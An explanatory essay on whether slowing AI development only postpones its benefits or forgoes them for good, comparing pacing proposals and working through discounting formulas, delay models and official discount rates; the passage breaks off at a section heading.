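# Does slowing AI postpone its benefits or forgo them for good?

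## What would a slowdown change, and what do "delayed" and "lost" mean?

Slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would give people more time to make it safe, but it would also make them wait longer for any benefits. Anyone weighing a slowdown has to judge how bad that wait would be. The answer depends a good deal on whether the benefits are delayed or lost, two outcomes that are easily confused.

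Suppose AI leads to a cure that would save 100 people a year, and a slowdown makes the cure arrive in 2031 instead of 2030. The cure still saves 100 people a year, starting one year later, so its benefits are delayed. But the 100 people it would have saved in 2030 die before it arrives, so they lose its benefits for good.

*Medical breakthroughs shouldn't take decades* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) is by someone in roughly that position, a contributor with ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. California voters authorized $3 billion for an institute of regenerative medicine in 2004, and the institute released its first therapy, for a rare immune disorder in children, in 2026. Children who develop the disorder from now on can have the therapy, but the contributor points out that someone with ALS cannot plan around a 22-year wait.

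### What people propose to slow

"Slowing AI" can mean a pause, a slower pace or later deployment. A pause stops the training of stronger models for a time. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. With a slower pace, training continues under some limit. With later deployment, a company finishes a model and then holds it back from users.

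*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), distinguishes six rules, including minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research, a requirement that developers use only older models to build new ones, and a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe. Under one of the pauses it studies, a laboratory gives all its computing power to its customers, so people would keep the AI they already have and might get more of it. A year's pause in training can therefore delay only the benefits that need a better model, whereas delaying deployment also delays the benefits of a model that already exists.

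The proposal that set off much of the argument in late 2026 came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on companies to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He sets out three steps:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
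3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* counts four levels within this step, the last of which is a full pause.

An Anthropic co-founder hopes that pacing AI development will gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He says pacing does not mean halting training. Developers would spend the extra time on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

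Amodei opens the essay with the benefits of AI, which he thinks could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. He mentions that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure just a few years later, too late to help him. Two paragraphs later he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits". That is a much larger loss, because without AI even patients in 2100 would lack the cures. His own plan asks for something far milder. If a year or two of slowdown moved his whole forecast by the same amount, 5–10 years would become 6–12. Some patients in 2032 would then miss cures they would otherwise have had, though patients in 2040 would have them either way.

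An earlier exchange contains the same ambiguity. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Collison (2025) asked whether the big risk was that regulation or slower progress would leave people missing out on a lot of welfare. "Missing out" could mean missing out for a year or for good. Amodei replied by talking about relatives he had lost to diseases that became curable a few years later. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) had already written that AI's basic development and many of its benefits, though not all, seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything. If he is right, a slowdown would mostly delay the benefits. But this is a forecast about market forces, and he mentions it only in passing as a reason to talk more about risks than benefits.

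The length of the delay is also in dispute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of AI's benefits. He promises that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this promise extremely weak. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic also wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier laboratory. By contrast, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

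If the cure were delayed by exactly as long as the slowdown lasted, which is a big assumption, about 4 more people would die with a 14-day slowdown, 200 with a two-year one and 1,000 with a decade-long one. People outside economics have begun to reason this way too. An episode of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses how much an eighteen-month pause would hold back cancer cures.

### How economists count a delay

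A policy passes a cost-benefit analysis if its total gains are larger than its total losses, measured in the same unit. If a slowdown saves 130 lives on average by making a disaster less likely, and loses 100 by delaying the cure, the net gain is 30 lives.

Much of the harm from a slowdown consists of forgone benefits, good things that no longer happen because of it, such as the 100 lives saved in 2030. Nobody can observe these, so an analyst has to compare the slowdown with a baseline, which is what would have happened without it. Baselines are easy to get wrong. If clinical trials would have kept the cure from patients until 2031 however fast AI moved, those 100 people would have died even without the slowdown. Hold-ups of that kind are common in medicine. The Los Angeles Times contributor blames faulty animal trials for setbacks of several years in the Californian therapy. AI might shorten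 such trials, or its benefits might have to wait for them.

The benefit stream is the extra welfare that people have each year with AI, compared with what they would have had without it. If a disease would kill 500 people a year without a cure from AI and 400 with it, the stream is 100 lives saved a year. The harm from a slowdown is measured differently, by comparing AI that arrives on time with AI that arrives late.

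Arguments about pacing AI often cite the size of its benefits without estimating how much of them a delay would forgo. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a policy group in Washington, warn that nobody should take slowing AI lightly, since AI could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour. They are surely right that this is a lot to put at stake. But most of the cures and robots may still arrive after a year's delay, so a policymaker can't yet infer from their value how much would be lost.

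Analysts usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. The discount rate is the percentage by which they reduce its value for each year of delay. At a rate of 3%, a benefit worth $100 next year counts for about $97 today, which is called its present value. The present value of a stream of benefits is the sum of the present values for each year, so $100 now and another $100 in a year come to about $197.

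When a benefit arrives later but is no smaller, people lose its time value, which is roughly the discount rate times the present value for each year of delay. At a 3% rate, benefits worth $1,000 today lose about $30 if they all arrive a year late. This modest loss assumes that the benefit eventually arrives in full, so it poorly describes what happened to the patients of 2030, who did not receive the full benefit.

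### Three curves

Late benefits can follow at least three different paths, and the steady cure is too simple an example to distinguish all of them. If the cure saves 100 lives every year, moving all its benefits one year later has the same effect as losing only the first year's benefits. In both cases, it saves no one in 2030 and 100 people in every year after that. The paths differ once the number of lives saved each year grows.

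Suppose AI saves 100 people in 2030, 200 in 2031, and so on up to 500 in 2034. The number then stays at 500 a year because there are no more patients to save. Now suppose a slowdown eliminates the benefits of 2030.

Under postponement, people reach every level of benefits, including the plateau, exactly one year late. Under catch-up, people lose the benefits of the waiting period in 2030, but the stream returns to its original path in 2031. Under permanent level loss, the stream resumes but stays below its original path in every later year. The 10% shortfall in the table is only illustrative.

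| Lives saved in | Original path | Postponement | Catch-up | Permanent level loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 180 |
| 2032 | 300 | 200 | 300 | 270 |
| 2033 | 400 | 300 | 400 | 360 |
| 2034 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 450 |
| 2035 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| 2036 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 450 |
| Shortfall by 2036 | – | 500 | 100 | 340 |

In this example, postponement loses five times as many lives as catch-up, even though "only delayed" sounds mild, because a growing stream of benefits falls short in every year of its growth. The total lost to a permanent level loss is still smaller than the total lost to postponement in 2036 and overtakes it only in 2040, but it then continues to rise by 50 lives a year indefinitely. The number of lives saved in 2032 alone would not show which path the world was on, since postponement and permanent level loss both leave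 that year below the original.

Which curve applies depends on what the slowdown interrupts. The slowdown postpones progress if each advance depends on the one before it and takes as long as it would have anyway. Gan describes a pure case in which a laboratory spends some months on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, reaching every milestone that many months late.

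In the same model, a delayed laboratory could begin to catch up because computing power keeps growing while it waits. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows fourfold in a year, so a laboratory that starts a year late can repeat the old path with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. If it still used half, it would move faster than the old schedule and win back some of the lost time. Permanent level loss would require a different mechanism, in which the wait destroys something that people do not rebuild, or a temporary rule becomes permanent.

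The share of benefits lost also depends on how many years an analyst counts. In one of Gan's policies, the laboratory gives all the computing power it can spare to safety research and leaves none for customers until development is complete. Customers lose the entire value of the service over the first two years but 13% of it over five, because better models and more computing power make the later years worth much more. These figures come from a scenario built on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they illustrate how the time horizon changes the result but are not a forecast.

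None of the three curves shows who receives the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom addresses this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares launching superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. The patient can wait for a safer method, but might die in the meantime, and waiting also postpones the better health that would follow a successful operation. These two losses need to be counted separately, because a patient who dies while waiting loses the whole benefit permanently, while one who lives to have the operation may lose only the value of having the benefit sooner.

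Even a patient who survives the wait may lose some of the benefit. If the operation gives ten good years from the day of surgery, waiting a year delays all ten but loses none. If it restores health only until an age at which the patient would die anyway, waiting a year reduces the ten good years to nine.

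## What does a year of delay cost under each model?

At a discount rate of 3%, the patient who waits a year for an operation loses the equivalent of about a quarter of a good year if all ten good years start a year later. If the wait reduces the ten good years to nine, the patient loses the equivalent of almost a whole good year.

The same arithmetic applies to a society that waits for AI. D is the length of the delay in years, r is the discount rate, and V is the present value of the benefit stream. Present values below are as of the day the benefits would have begun without a slowdown. If that day is years away, discounting to today shrinks every figure by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same.

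The simplest method is continuous discounting, which shrinks a benefit a little at every moment instead of once a year. At a discount rate of r, a benefit D years away counts for e^(−rD) of its size, where e is about 2.718. At 3%, a benefit one year away keeps 97.04% of its value, compared with 97.09% under yearly discounting, so the two methods give nearly the same result.

### Three formulas

Under postponement, each benefit keeps a fraction e^(−rD) of its present value, so the whole stream does too. People lose the rest:

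Cost of postponement = V(1 − e^(−rD))

For a short delay, the loss is about rDV, which is the time value. Postponing the benefits by one year at a 3% discount rate reduces V by 2.96%, close to the 3% that rDV gives. This approximation gets worse as the delay gets longer. A ten-year postponement at 7% reduces V by 50%, but rDV gives 70%, so anyone weighing the many years of slowdown that Lifland has in mind needs the full formula.

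This percentage is the same however the benefits are spread over time. A one-off benefit that comes a year late loses 3.0% of its value at a 3% discount rate and 6.8% at 7%. A century of growing benefits, delayed by a year, loses the same share of a much larger V.

The analyst must value the late stream as of the original date. If it is valued as of its own later start, it is still worth V, and the delay appears to cost nothing. In *Scale, Timing, Length and Inter-Dependencies in Project Selection*, a textbook chapter on cost-benefit analysis, Jenkins, Kuo and Harberger (2011) tell planners to use one valuation date for all the starting times they compare.

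Under catch-up, only the waiting period matters. If B(t) is the yearly rate of benefits at time t, then:

Cost of catch-up = the sum of e^(−rt)B(t) over the waiting period, from 0 to D

If the benefits are a constant b a year, the loss from delay is b(1 − e^(−rD))/r, or slightly less than b for each year of waiting.

A permanent level loss of a fixed amount L every year has the shortest formula:

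Cost of a permanent loss = L/r

A permanent loss of L per year costs L/r today, because that sum, earning interest at rate r, would pay out L every year forever. At 3% the cost is about 33 times the yearly loss, and at 7% about 14 times. If the loss begins only after a wait of D years, its cost is multiplied by e^(−rD), and the total also includes the benefits people missed during the wait.

All three formulas take D as known, but nobody knows in advance how long a slowdown would last. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a paper on whether developers should let anyone download powerful models, offers a way to handle that. There, people shut out of a restricted model wait a random time until they find a substitute. If they find one at a constant rate of λ a year, they wait 1/λ years on average and keep λ/(λ + r) of the value of steady access.

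Commey's baseline for defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain software, is a rate of 0.70 a year, or an average wait of 1.43 years. With a 3% discount rate, the formula gives a loss of 4.1%, compared with 4.2% for a wait of exactly 1.43 years. If the average wait is ten years, the loss is 23%, compared with 26% for exactly ten. For a given average wait, uncertainty about its length therefore slightly reduces the expected loss, because each further year of waiting adds less to the loss than the year before. This holds only if the benefits eventually arrive, because a slowdown with some chance of lasting forever has no finite average length.

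### Where "a year's benefits" and "time value" are the same sum

If AI's benefits would be the same every year and continue forever, losing one year of them is equivalent to losing the time value of them all by receiving them a year later. People who object that a year's pause would throw away a year of benefits and those who reply that it would only postpone them are therefore both right, and are describing the same loss.

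A flat stream of b a year for ever is worth V = b/r. At a 3% discount rate, $30 a year is worth $1,000 today, and a year's interest on that $1,000 is also $30. The exact cost of a year's delay is (b/r)(1 − e^(−r)), or $29.55, under both postponement and catch-up. The two models give the same result because a flat stream doesn't grow, so starting it a year late doesn't reduce the benefit in any later year.

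An irrigation dam example in the chapter by Jenkins and colleagues gives the same result with construction costs included. The dam costs 5,000 to build and brings in 540 a year forever, which is worth 5,400 at a 10% discount rate, so the project's net value is 400. Building it a year late forgoes 540 but leaves the 5,000 free to earn 500 elsewhere. The net cost of the delay is 40, exactly 10% of the project's net value. An analyst of AI should likewise subtract from V any spending that a slowdown would postpone, for example on data centres. Otherwise the analysis will overstate the cost of delay.

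Analysts who rank projects often assume a flat stream of benefits to save work. Pannell Discussions' post *Ranking environmental projects 8* suggests a benefit curve with only two features, the peak level and the year in which the project reaches it. The benefits then stay at that level for ever, and the analyst needs to discount just one number. This may be good enough for a wetland, but using it for AI assumes away the difference between postponement and catch-up.

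### One year's delay, worked through

The table applies the formulas to streams of different shapes, and its entries are not estimates of what AI will bring. The 3% and 7% rates appear in Circular A-4, the American government's guidance on analysing regulations. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the 2003 version uses 3% for consumption and 7% for investment. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023, and the Trump administration then reinstated the 2003 version.

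Arithmetic: the cost of a one-year delay, in units of one year's benefits at the starting rate

| Benefit stream | Effect of the delay | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and endless | Postponement or catch-up | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Flat for 20 years | Postponement of all 20 years | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Flat for 20 years | Loss of the first year, with a fixed end date | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Growing 2% a year, endless | Postponement | 2.96 | 1.35 |
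| Growing 2% a year, endless | Catch-up | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Flat and endless | Loss of the first year, then of a tenth of every later year | 4.22 | 2.30 |
| One-off benefit | Postponement | 3.0% of the benefit | 6.8% of the benefit |

The second decimal place means little because it depends on when in the year benefits are assumed to arrive. ATAP, the Australian guidelines for appraising transport projects, treats all of a year's benefits as if they came on its last day. With that convention, the top row would be 0.97 and 0.93.

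The differences between rows are far larger than that. At 3%, the loss from a year's delay ranges from less than half a year's benefits to more than four years' worth, so anyone who quotes a single figure has chosen a row, perhaps without noticing.

### Does the last year move too?

The two rows for a 20-year stream differ only in whether the end date moves. If the whole stream shifts by a year, people lose the first year of benefits and gain a twenty-first. At 3%, that extra year is worth 0.54 of a year's benefits today, which reduces the loss from 0.99 to 0.44. If the end date stays fixed, people gain no extra year and the loss remains 0.99.

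Godinho and Dias (2010) faced this choice in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Optimal Timing of Road Infrastructures*, when working out when to build a Portuguese road. One established technique counts benefits over an equally long period whatever the starting year. They accept this for a copper mine that will run out, because it holds the same amount of copper whenever it opens, but not for a road, which a government can repair or rebuild as long as people want to drive on it. They therefore count the road's benefits up to the same final year, whatever the starting year.

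AI could resemble either model. Suppose AI finds a cure in 2030 that ordinary research would have found in 2050. AI then gives people 20 extra years of the cure. Because that period ends in 2050 even if AI arrives late, a one-year slowdown loses a full year of the cure. AI would resemble the mine if its benefits came as a fixed quantity that people used up at the same pace whenever they started. Few such benefits come to mind, but one example is a surgery that gives a patient ten good years whenever it is done.

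Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) points out that in a model where progress never ends, there is always another year of progress to bring forward, so the question of what happens to the last year doesn't arise.

### What the discount rate does

When a 20-year stream of benefits moves as a whole, a higher discount rate raises the cost of delay. Going from a 3% rate to 7% raises the cost of a one-year delay from 0.44 to 0.73, because the twenty-first year that people get in exchange for the first is worth only 0.24 at 7%.

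When the loss is permanent, a higher discount rate instead lowers the total, because far-off losses count for less. The discounted loss of the first year's benefits and a tenth of every later year's falls from 4.22 to 2.30.

A higher discount rate has two effects on the loss from a year's delay. It raises the share of V that people lose from 3.0% to 6.8%, but it also lowers V. For the flat, endless stream, V falls from 33 years' worth of benefits to 14, and the two effects almost cancel. For the 20-year stream, V falls only from 15 to 11, so the loss rises. For the growing stream, V falls from 100 to 20 because so much of its value lies far in the future, and the loss falls by more than half.

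So a critic of slowing AI can't make every kind of delay look worse by arguing for a higher discount rate. A critic who fears that a slowdown would leave people permanently poorer needs a low rate to make that loss look large. The cost of delaying the 20-year stream does rise with the rate, but only up to about 19%, far above any rate governments use, and then it falls.

### Growth that waits and growth that doesn't

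If AI's benefits grow 2% a year and are discounted at 3%, postponing them all by a year loses 2.96 times as much value as forgoing only the first year's benefits. The year of waiting accounts for 1.00 of that. The other 1.96 comes after AI arrives, because each year then brings only the benefits that the previous year would have brought without the delay.

Whether this second part exists depends on whether the benefits grow with outside conditions or with the time since they began. A road opened a year late carries as much traffic in 2040 as it would have if it had opened on time, because traffic depends on how many people live nearby and how rich they are. An orchard planted a year late produces less fruit in 2040 because its trees are younger.

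Jenkins and colleagues use this distinction in their rules for timing. If a project's benefits rise with calendar time and its construction cost stays the same, delaying it by a year loses only the first year's benefits. The planner compares those benefits with what the construction money would earn elsewhere in a year, and waits if the money would earn more. ATAP recommends a similar test, in which planners divide the first year's net benefits by the investment and build in the first year the result exceeds the discount rate, provided certain assumptions hold.

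Both rules are based on a single year of benefits. This makes sense for a road, since the traffic of later years will be there however late the road opens. For an orchard, it would miss the second part of the cost, which is two thirds of the total for the growing stream at 3%.

AI models improve through research that builds on earlier research, so a pause in training delays later research. But the number of patients, the supply of chips and companies' skill in using software may keep growing during the pause. Gan includes both kinds of growth in one formula. The monthly value of a laboratory's services to its customers is the square root of the quality of its model times the computing power it gives them. Model quality depends on how far development has progressed, while computing power depends on the calendar date.

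In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that reaches a milestone one year late therefore reaches it with four times the computing power. If it gives customers the same share as before, its services at that milestone are worth twice what they would have been on the original schedule. Delaying every milestone by a year therefore does more than shift the same benefits back by a year. In the policy of this type with the smallest loss that Gan finds, the laboratory works on safety alone for 7.5 months and then repeats its old path. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services, even though the safety work takes up an eighth of that time.

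The growing stream can also have a mixed case, in which half of its 2% growth comes from AI research, which a slowdown delays, and half from sources the slowdown doesn't affect. After a year's delay, the stream runs 1% below its original path instead of 2%. The cost is then 1.98 at a 3% discount rate and 1.16 at 7%, roughly halfway between catch-up and postponement.

### When a postponed stream is also a smaller one

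Under steady exponential growth, the line between a late stream and a smaller one disappears. If benefits start at b and grow at a rate g, they stand at be^(gt) after t years. Postpone them by D years and they stand at be^(g(t−D)), which is the original figure multiplied by e^(−gD). From the end of the wait onwards, then, the stream is smaller than it would have been by the same proportion in every year:

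Permanent proportional loss = 1 − e^(−gD)

If benefits grow 2% a year, a one-year delay leaves them 1.98% lower in every later year. The yearly totals would be the same if AI had come on time but done about 2% less good forever. So even benefits that are "merely postponed" can involve a loss that is never made up. Faster growth makes the loss larger, and at 30% a one-year delay leaves benefits 26% lower in every later year for as long as the growth lasts.

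In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the same is true of humanity's progress as a whole. If value grew exponentially until humanity's end, bringing progress forward would improve every future moment by the same proportion. But he doubts that value could grow exponentially over very long periods.

That doubt matters for the 2.96 in the table. The 2% gap applies to an ever larger stream, and at a discount rate of 3% its present value shrinks by only about 1% a year. If the benefits would have begun in 2030, half of the cost after the wait would fall later than 2100. Raising the growth rate from 2% to 2.5% doubles the cost of a one-year delay to 5.9. At 3% growth, the same as the discount rate, the present value of an endless stream is infinite and the formula breaks down. A case against a pause should not rest on a figure that depends so heavily on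 the distant future and the assumed growth rate.

Suppose instead that the stream grows by 2% a year for 50 years and then stays flat. At a 3% discount rate, the loss from a year's delay is 1.76, compared with 2.96 if growth never ends. At 7% the loss is 1.32, close to the 1.35 for endless growth, because little of the value at that rate comes after year 50.

### Streams that level off

Many of AI's benefits probably level off, as the lives saved in the earlier example do at 500 a year. If such a benefit is delayed by a year, the gap in yearly benefits closes once the delayed benefit reaches the same level.

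The undiscounted total is 500 lives, or one year at the final level. Each year's gap is the difference between that year's level and the previous year's, so when the gaps are added up, everything cancels except the final level. The total therefore doesn't depend on the route to the plateau or on the size of the benefits in the year of the pause. Ord finds much the same for humanity's whole future if its end date stays fixed, except that a delayed world spends its extra year at today's level rather than at zero. The loss is then a year at the final level minus a year at today's.

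Estimating the loss from a pause by what AI does now can therefore make it look too small. If AI's annual benefits eventually reach fifty times their starting level, a year's postponement eventually loses fifty times the first year's benefits, before discounting. Under catch-up, the loss would be only the first year's benefits.

Discounting reduces the totals but doesn't change their order in this example. The table below is again an illustrative calculation. It uses the same three paths as the earlier example, including the permanent 10% shortfall, and discounts lives back to 2030 as if they were any other benefit.

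| Path after losing 2030 | Lives, undiscounted | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | 500 | 471 | 437 |
| Catch-up | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Permanent level loss | No limit | 1,685 | 736 |

The loss from postponement hardly changes with the discount rate here, because all of it comes within five years. The permanent loss shrinks by more than half as the rate rises from 3% to 7%, but it remains the largest.

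### Losses that fade

L/r is the total loss if the shortfall is permanent. If people slowly make it up, closing the remaining gap at a rate of k a year, the total loss falls to L/(r + k). Ord allows for changes that fade in this way, with a decay curve that can bring the effect down to zero or to a smaller lasting size.

When the flat stream loses its first year and then a tenth of its benefits permanently, the total loss from the delay is 4.22 at a 3% discount rate and 2.30 at 7%. If the shortfall instead closes at 10% a year, those losses fall to 1.73 and 1.51, respectively. Even a fairly slow recovery removes most of the difference between a permanent loss and catch-up. Whether people would recover at all is a question about growth that no formula can settle.

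A permanent shortfall of a tenth is worse when the stream of benefits is growing, because the amount lost grows with it. With 2% growth, the total loss from missing the first year and a tenth of everything afterwards is 10.9 at a 3% discount rate and 2.9 at 7%.

We can also convert a permanent loss into years of postponement. Postponement reduces V by a share 1 − e^(−rD), and losing a fixed proportion of every year's benefits reduces V by that same proportion, however those benefits are spread over time. Losing a tenth of AI's benefits for good is therefore as bad as postponing all of them by three and a half years at a 3% discount rate, or by a year and a half at 7%.

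## Which discount rate applies, and what if it is close to zero?

The discount rate determines how many years of delay are as bad as a given permanent loss. Two people could therefore agree on everything a slowdown would do and still disagree about whether the delay or the permanent loss is worse. To choose a rate, they have to decide why a later benefit should count for less.

### The Ramsey rule

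Economists have two main reasons for discounting. People may care less about welfare just because it comes later, which is pure time preference. People will also probably be richer later, so an extra $100 will do them less good than it would do people today. The Ramsey rule, named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

r = d + h × g

Here d is the rate of pure time preference and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The curvature of utility, h, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If h is 1, an extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if h is 2, it does a quarter as much.

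With d at 1% and growth at 2%, the discount rate is 3% if h is 1 and 5% if h is 2.

### Discounting money and discounting welfare

The growth part of the rule, h × g, applies only to benefits measured in money. Ord accepts that interest rates, economic growth and the falling value of extra money are good reasons to discount money. But they are not reasons to discount welfare itself, because a given amount of welfare is the same amount whether a rich or a poor person has it.

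The benefit stream is measured in welfare, so strictly speaking it should be discounted only for pure time preference. The 3% and 7% rates in the earlier tables are appropriate for benefits already converted into money.

British officials have long made this distinction for health. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) reviewed the discount rates in the Green Book, the Treasury's guidance on judging public projects. The version they reviewed had a standard rate of 3.5% and a health rate of 1.5%, because the health rate left out the 2% that came from growth. Freeman and Groom would rather convert health into money year by year and use the standard rate. The two methods give nearly the same answer if the money value of health rises by 2% a year.

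Leaving out growth matters most when the loss is permanent. In the earlier example of a cure that eventually saves 500 people a year, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% raises the loss from postponement only from 471 lives to 485, but it doubles the loss from the permanent 10% shortfall, from 1,685 lives to about 3,350. An analyst who discounts lives at the same rate as money could therefore miss half of a permanent loss, but only a small part of the loss from postponement.

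### The official rates

American agencies are again using two discount rates, 3% and 7%. The 7% rate is the average pre-tax return on private capital, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute in Washington. The 3% rate comes from the inflation-adjusted return on long-term government debt over the 30 years before 2003, according to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA, 2017).

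The White House budget office repeated this exercise for its 2023 revision, using average yields on ten-year government bonds from 1993 to 2022, when interest rates were lower (OMB 2023). The resulting 2% rate applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 until February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump's order reinstating the 2003 version, also requires agencies to pick at least ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one. The order contains no argument about discounting, so it gives no reason to think that 3% is closer to the truth than 2%. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 text of the guidance on federal programmes.

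The higher rate is in everyday use. OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, gives an example in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* in which an ongoing cost of $200 million counts as $187 million if it begins a year later.

Britain has moved the other way, lowering its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026). EconoTimes' *HM Treasury Adds Green Book Discount Rate Review Response* (2026) dates the Treasury's formal response to 28 October 2026. The old 3.5% was made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth (with a curvature of 1), and 1% for catastrophe risk.

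Freeman and Groom recommended the new figure. They cut expected growth to 1.5%, raised curvature to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes saving more valuable. These changes gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2%, partly because inflation-linked government bonds paid about that much. They then added 1% because most public projects bring the largest benefits when the economy is already doing well. They warned against taking the Ramsey rule too literally, and their rounding shows how much the result depends on judgement.

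| Rate | Where it comes from | Share of the benefits' value lost by a one-year postponement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Proposed British rate for "social insurance" projects | 1.5% |
| 2% | American rate of 2023, since withdrawn | 2.0% |
| 3% | British headline rate and lower American rate | 3.0% |
| 3.5% | Former British headline rate | 3.4% |
| 7% | Higher American rate | 6.8% |

Freeman and Groom propose the 1.5% rate for projects that protect society from severe shocks, such as pandemic preparedness, though only with the Treasury's permission. An AI slowdown meant to prevent a catastrophe resembles such a project. If the Treasury agreed, officials might discount the losses it averts at 1.5% and the benefits it delays at 3%. An averted loss 30 years away would then count for 64% of its full value instead of 41%. But the resemblance is loose, because the case for the lower rate depends on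 survivors being poorer and needing the help more, and some AI catastrophes would leave no survivors.

For their review, Freeman and Groom also surveyed a wide range of people with an interest in the rate. Most favoured basing it on society's preferences about time, as the Ramsey rule does, and many wanted lower rates for benefits further off. The review therefore recommends 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. Many respondents expected consumption growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century, far from the boom that many people expect from AI.

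Some economists reject the Ramsey rule for judging public policies. Broughel (2017), in *The Social Discount Rate*, thinks it conflicts with basic principles of cost-benefit analysis. Burgess (2018), in *The Appropriate Measure of the Social Discount Rate*, would base the rate on what the money could have earned or bought elsewhere, about 7% in the United States. This makes sense for a dam, because the government could have left the money with private investors. It makes less sense for a cure delayed by a slowdown, because patients can't invest the cure they are waiting for and earn a return on it. A 7% rate therefore suits the data-centre spending that a slowdown would postpone better than it suits AI's benefits.

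### Faster growth raises the rate

All of these official rates are based on past data. The American 3% comes from bond yields before 2003, and the 2% growth figure in the old British rate is the average from 1949 to 1999. If AI greatly speeds up growth, neither figure will describe the economy in which AI's benefits arrive.

If AI raises growth to 10% a year and pure time preference is 1%, the Ramsey rate becomes 11% when h is 1 and 21% when h is 2. Assuming 10% growth while still discounting at 3% would give a share of the economy's output an infinite present value, so even a day's delay would appear to cost an infinite amount.

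Freeman and Groom complain that some British departments make a milder version of this mistake, expecting the benefits of their projects to grow at a rate that doesn't match the growth assumed in the discount rate. For "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate itself, Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the standard rate and calculating the effects on welfare directly.

### What a year without growth would cost

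The Ramsey rule allows a simple version of that calculation for a growth freeze, in which growth stops for a year and then resumes at its old rate from the level where it stopped.

1. After the freeze, people are always a year behind, so consumption is lower by a proportion of roughly g in every later year.
2. The missing amount grows along with the economy, at a rate of g.
3. The analyst discounts it at the Ramsey rate, d + hg. Growth cancels part of this, so the present value of each later year's loss shrinks at a rate of d + (h − 1)g.

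Adding up all the years gives:

Cost of a one-year growth freeze ≈ g / (d + (h − 1)g)

The formula gives the loss from the freeze in years of current consumption. A loss of 2 means the freeze is as bad as losing twice what people now consume in a year, valued at what a little extra consumption is worth to them today. The formula works only if the denominator is positive.

Arithmetic: the cost of a one-year growth freeze, in years of current consumption, with pure time preference at 1%

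| Growth rate | h = 1 | h = 1.25 | h = 1.5 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 30 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| Upper limit, however fast the growth | None | 4 | 2 | 1 |

If h is 1, the loss from a freeze is proportional to the growth rate, so a freeze when growth is 10% is five times as bad as one when growth is 2%. If h is 2, the loss never exceeds one year's consumption, because fast growth makes later people so rich that the extra money they miss would have done them little good.

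So expecting explosive growth from AI isn't enough to conclude that a pause would be a disaster, because curvature must also be low. Freeman and Groom think the most likely range for Britain is 1 to 1.5, which rules out the reassuring figures in the last column. With their values, a curvature of 1.25 and pure time preference of 0.5%, a one-year freeze loses the equivalent of 1.7 years of consumption at 1.5% growth and 3.3 years at 10%.

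These figures overstate the loss from slowing AI, because the rest of the economy would keep growing. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, and a slowdown holds it at 2% for one more year, people end up about 8% behind where they would have been, instead of 10%. Every figure in the 10% row therefore falls by a fifth.

The largest figures also depend on growth that never ends. If h is 1 and growth is 10%, the cost is 10 years of consumption, and half of it comes more than 69 years after the freeze. If the boom lasted only 20 years and consumption then stayed flat, the delayed economy would reach the same plateau a year late, and the cost would fall to 1.8 years of consumption. If h is 2, half of the cost comes within about six years, so what happens in the next century hardly affects the total.

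The formula also leaves out anything that people can't buy, including the lives of those who die during the freeze.

### Four ways to change the future

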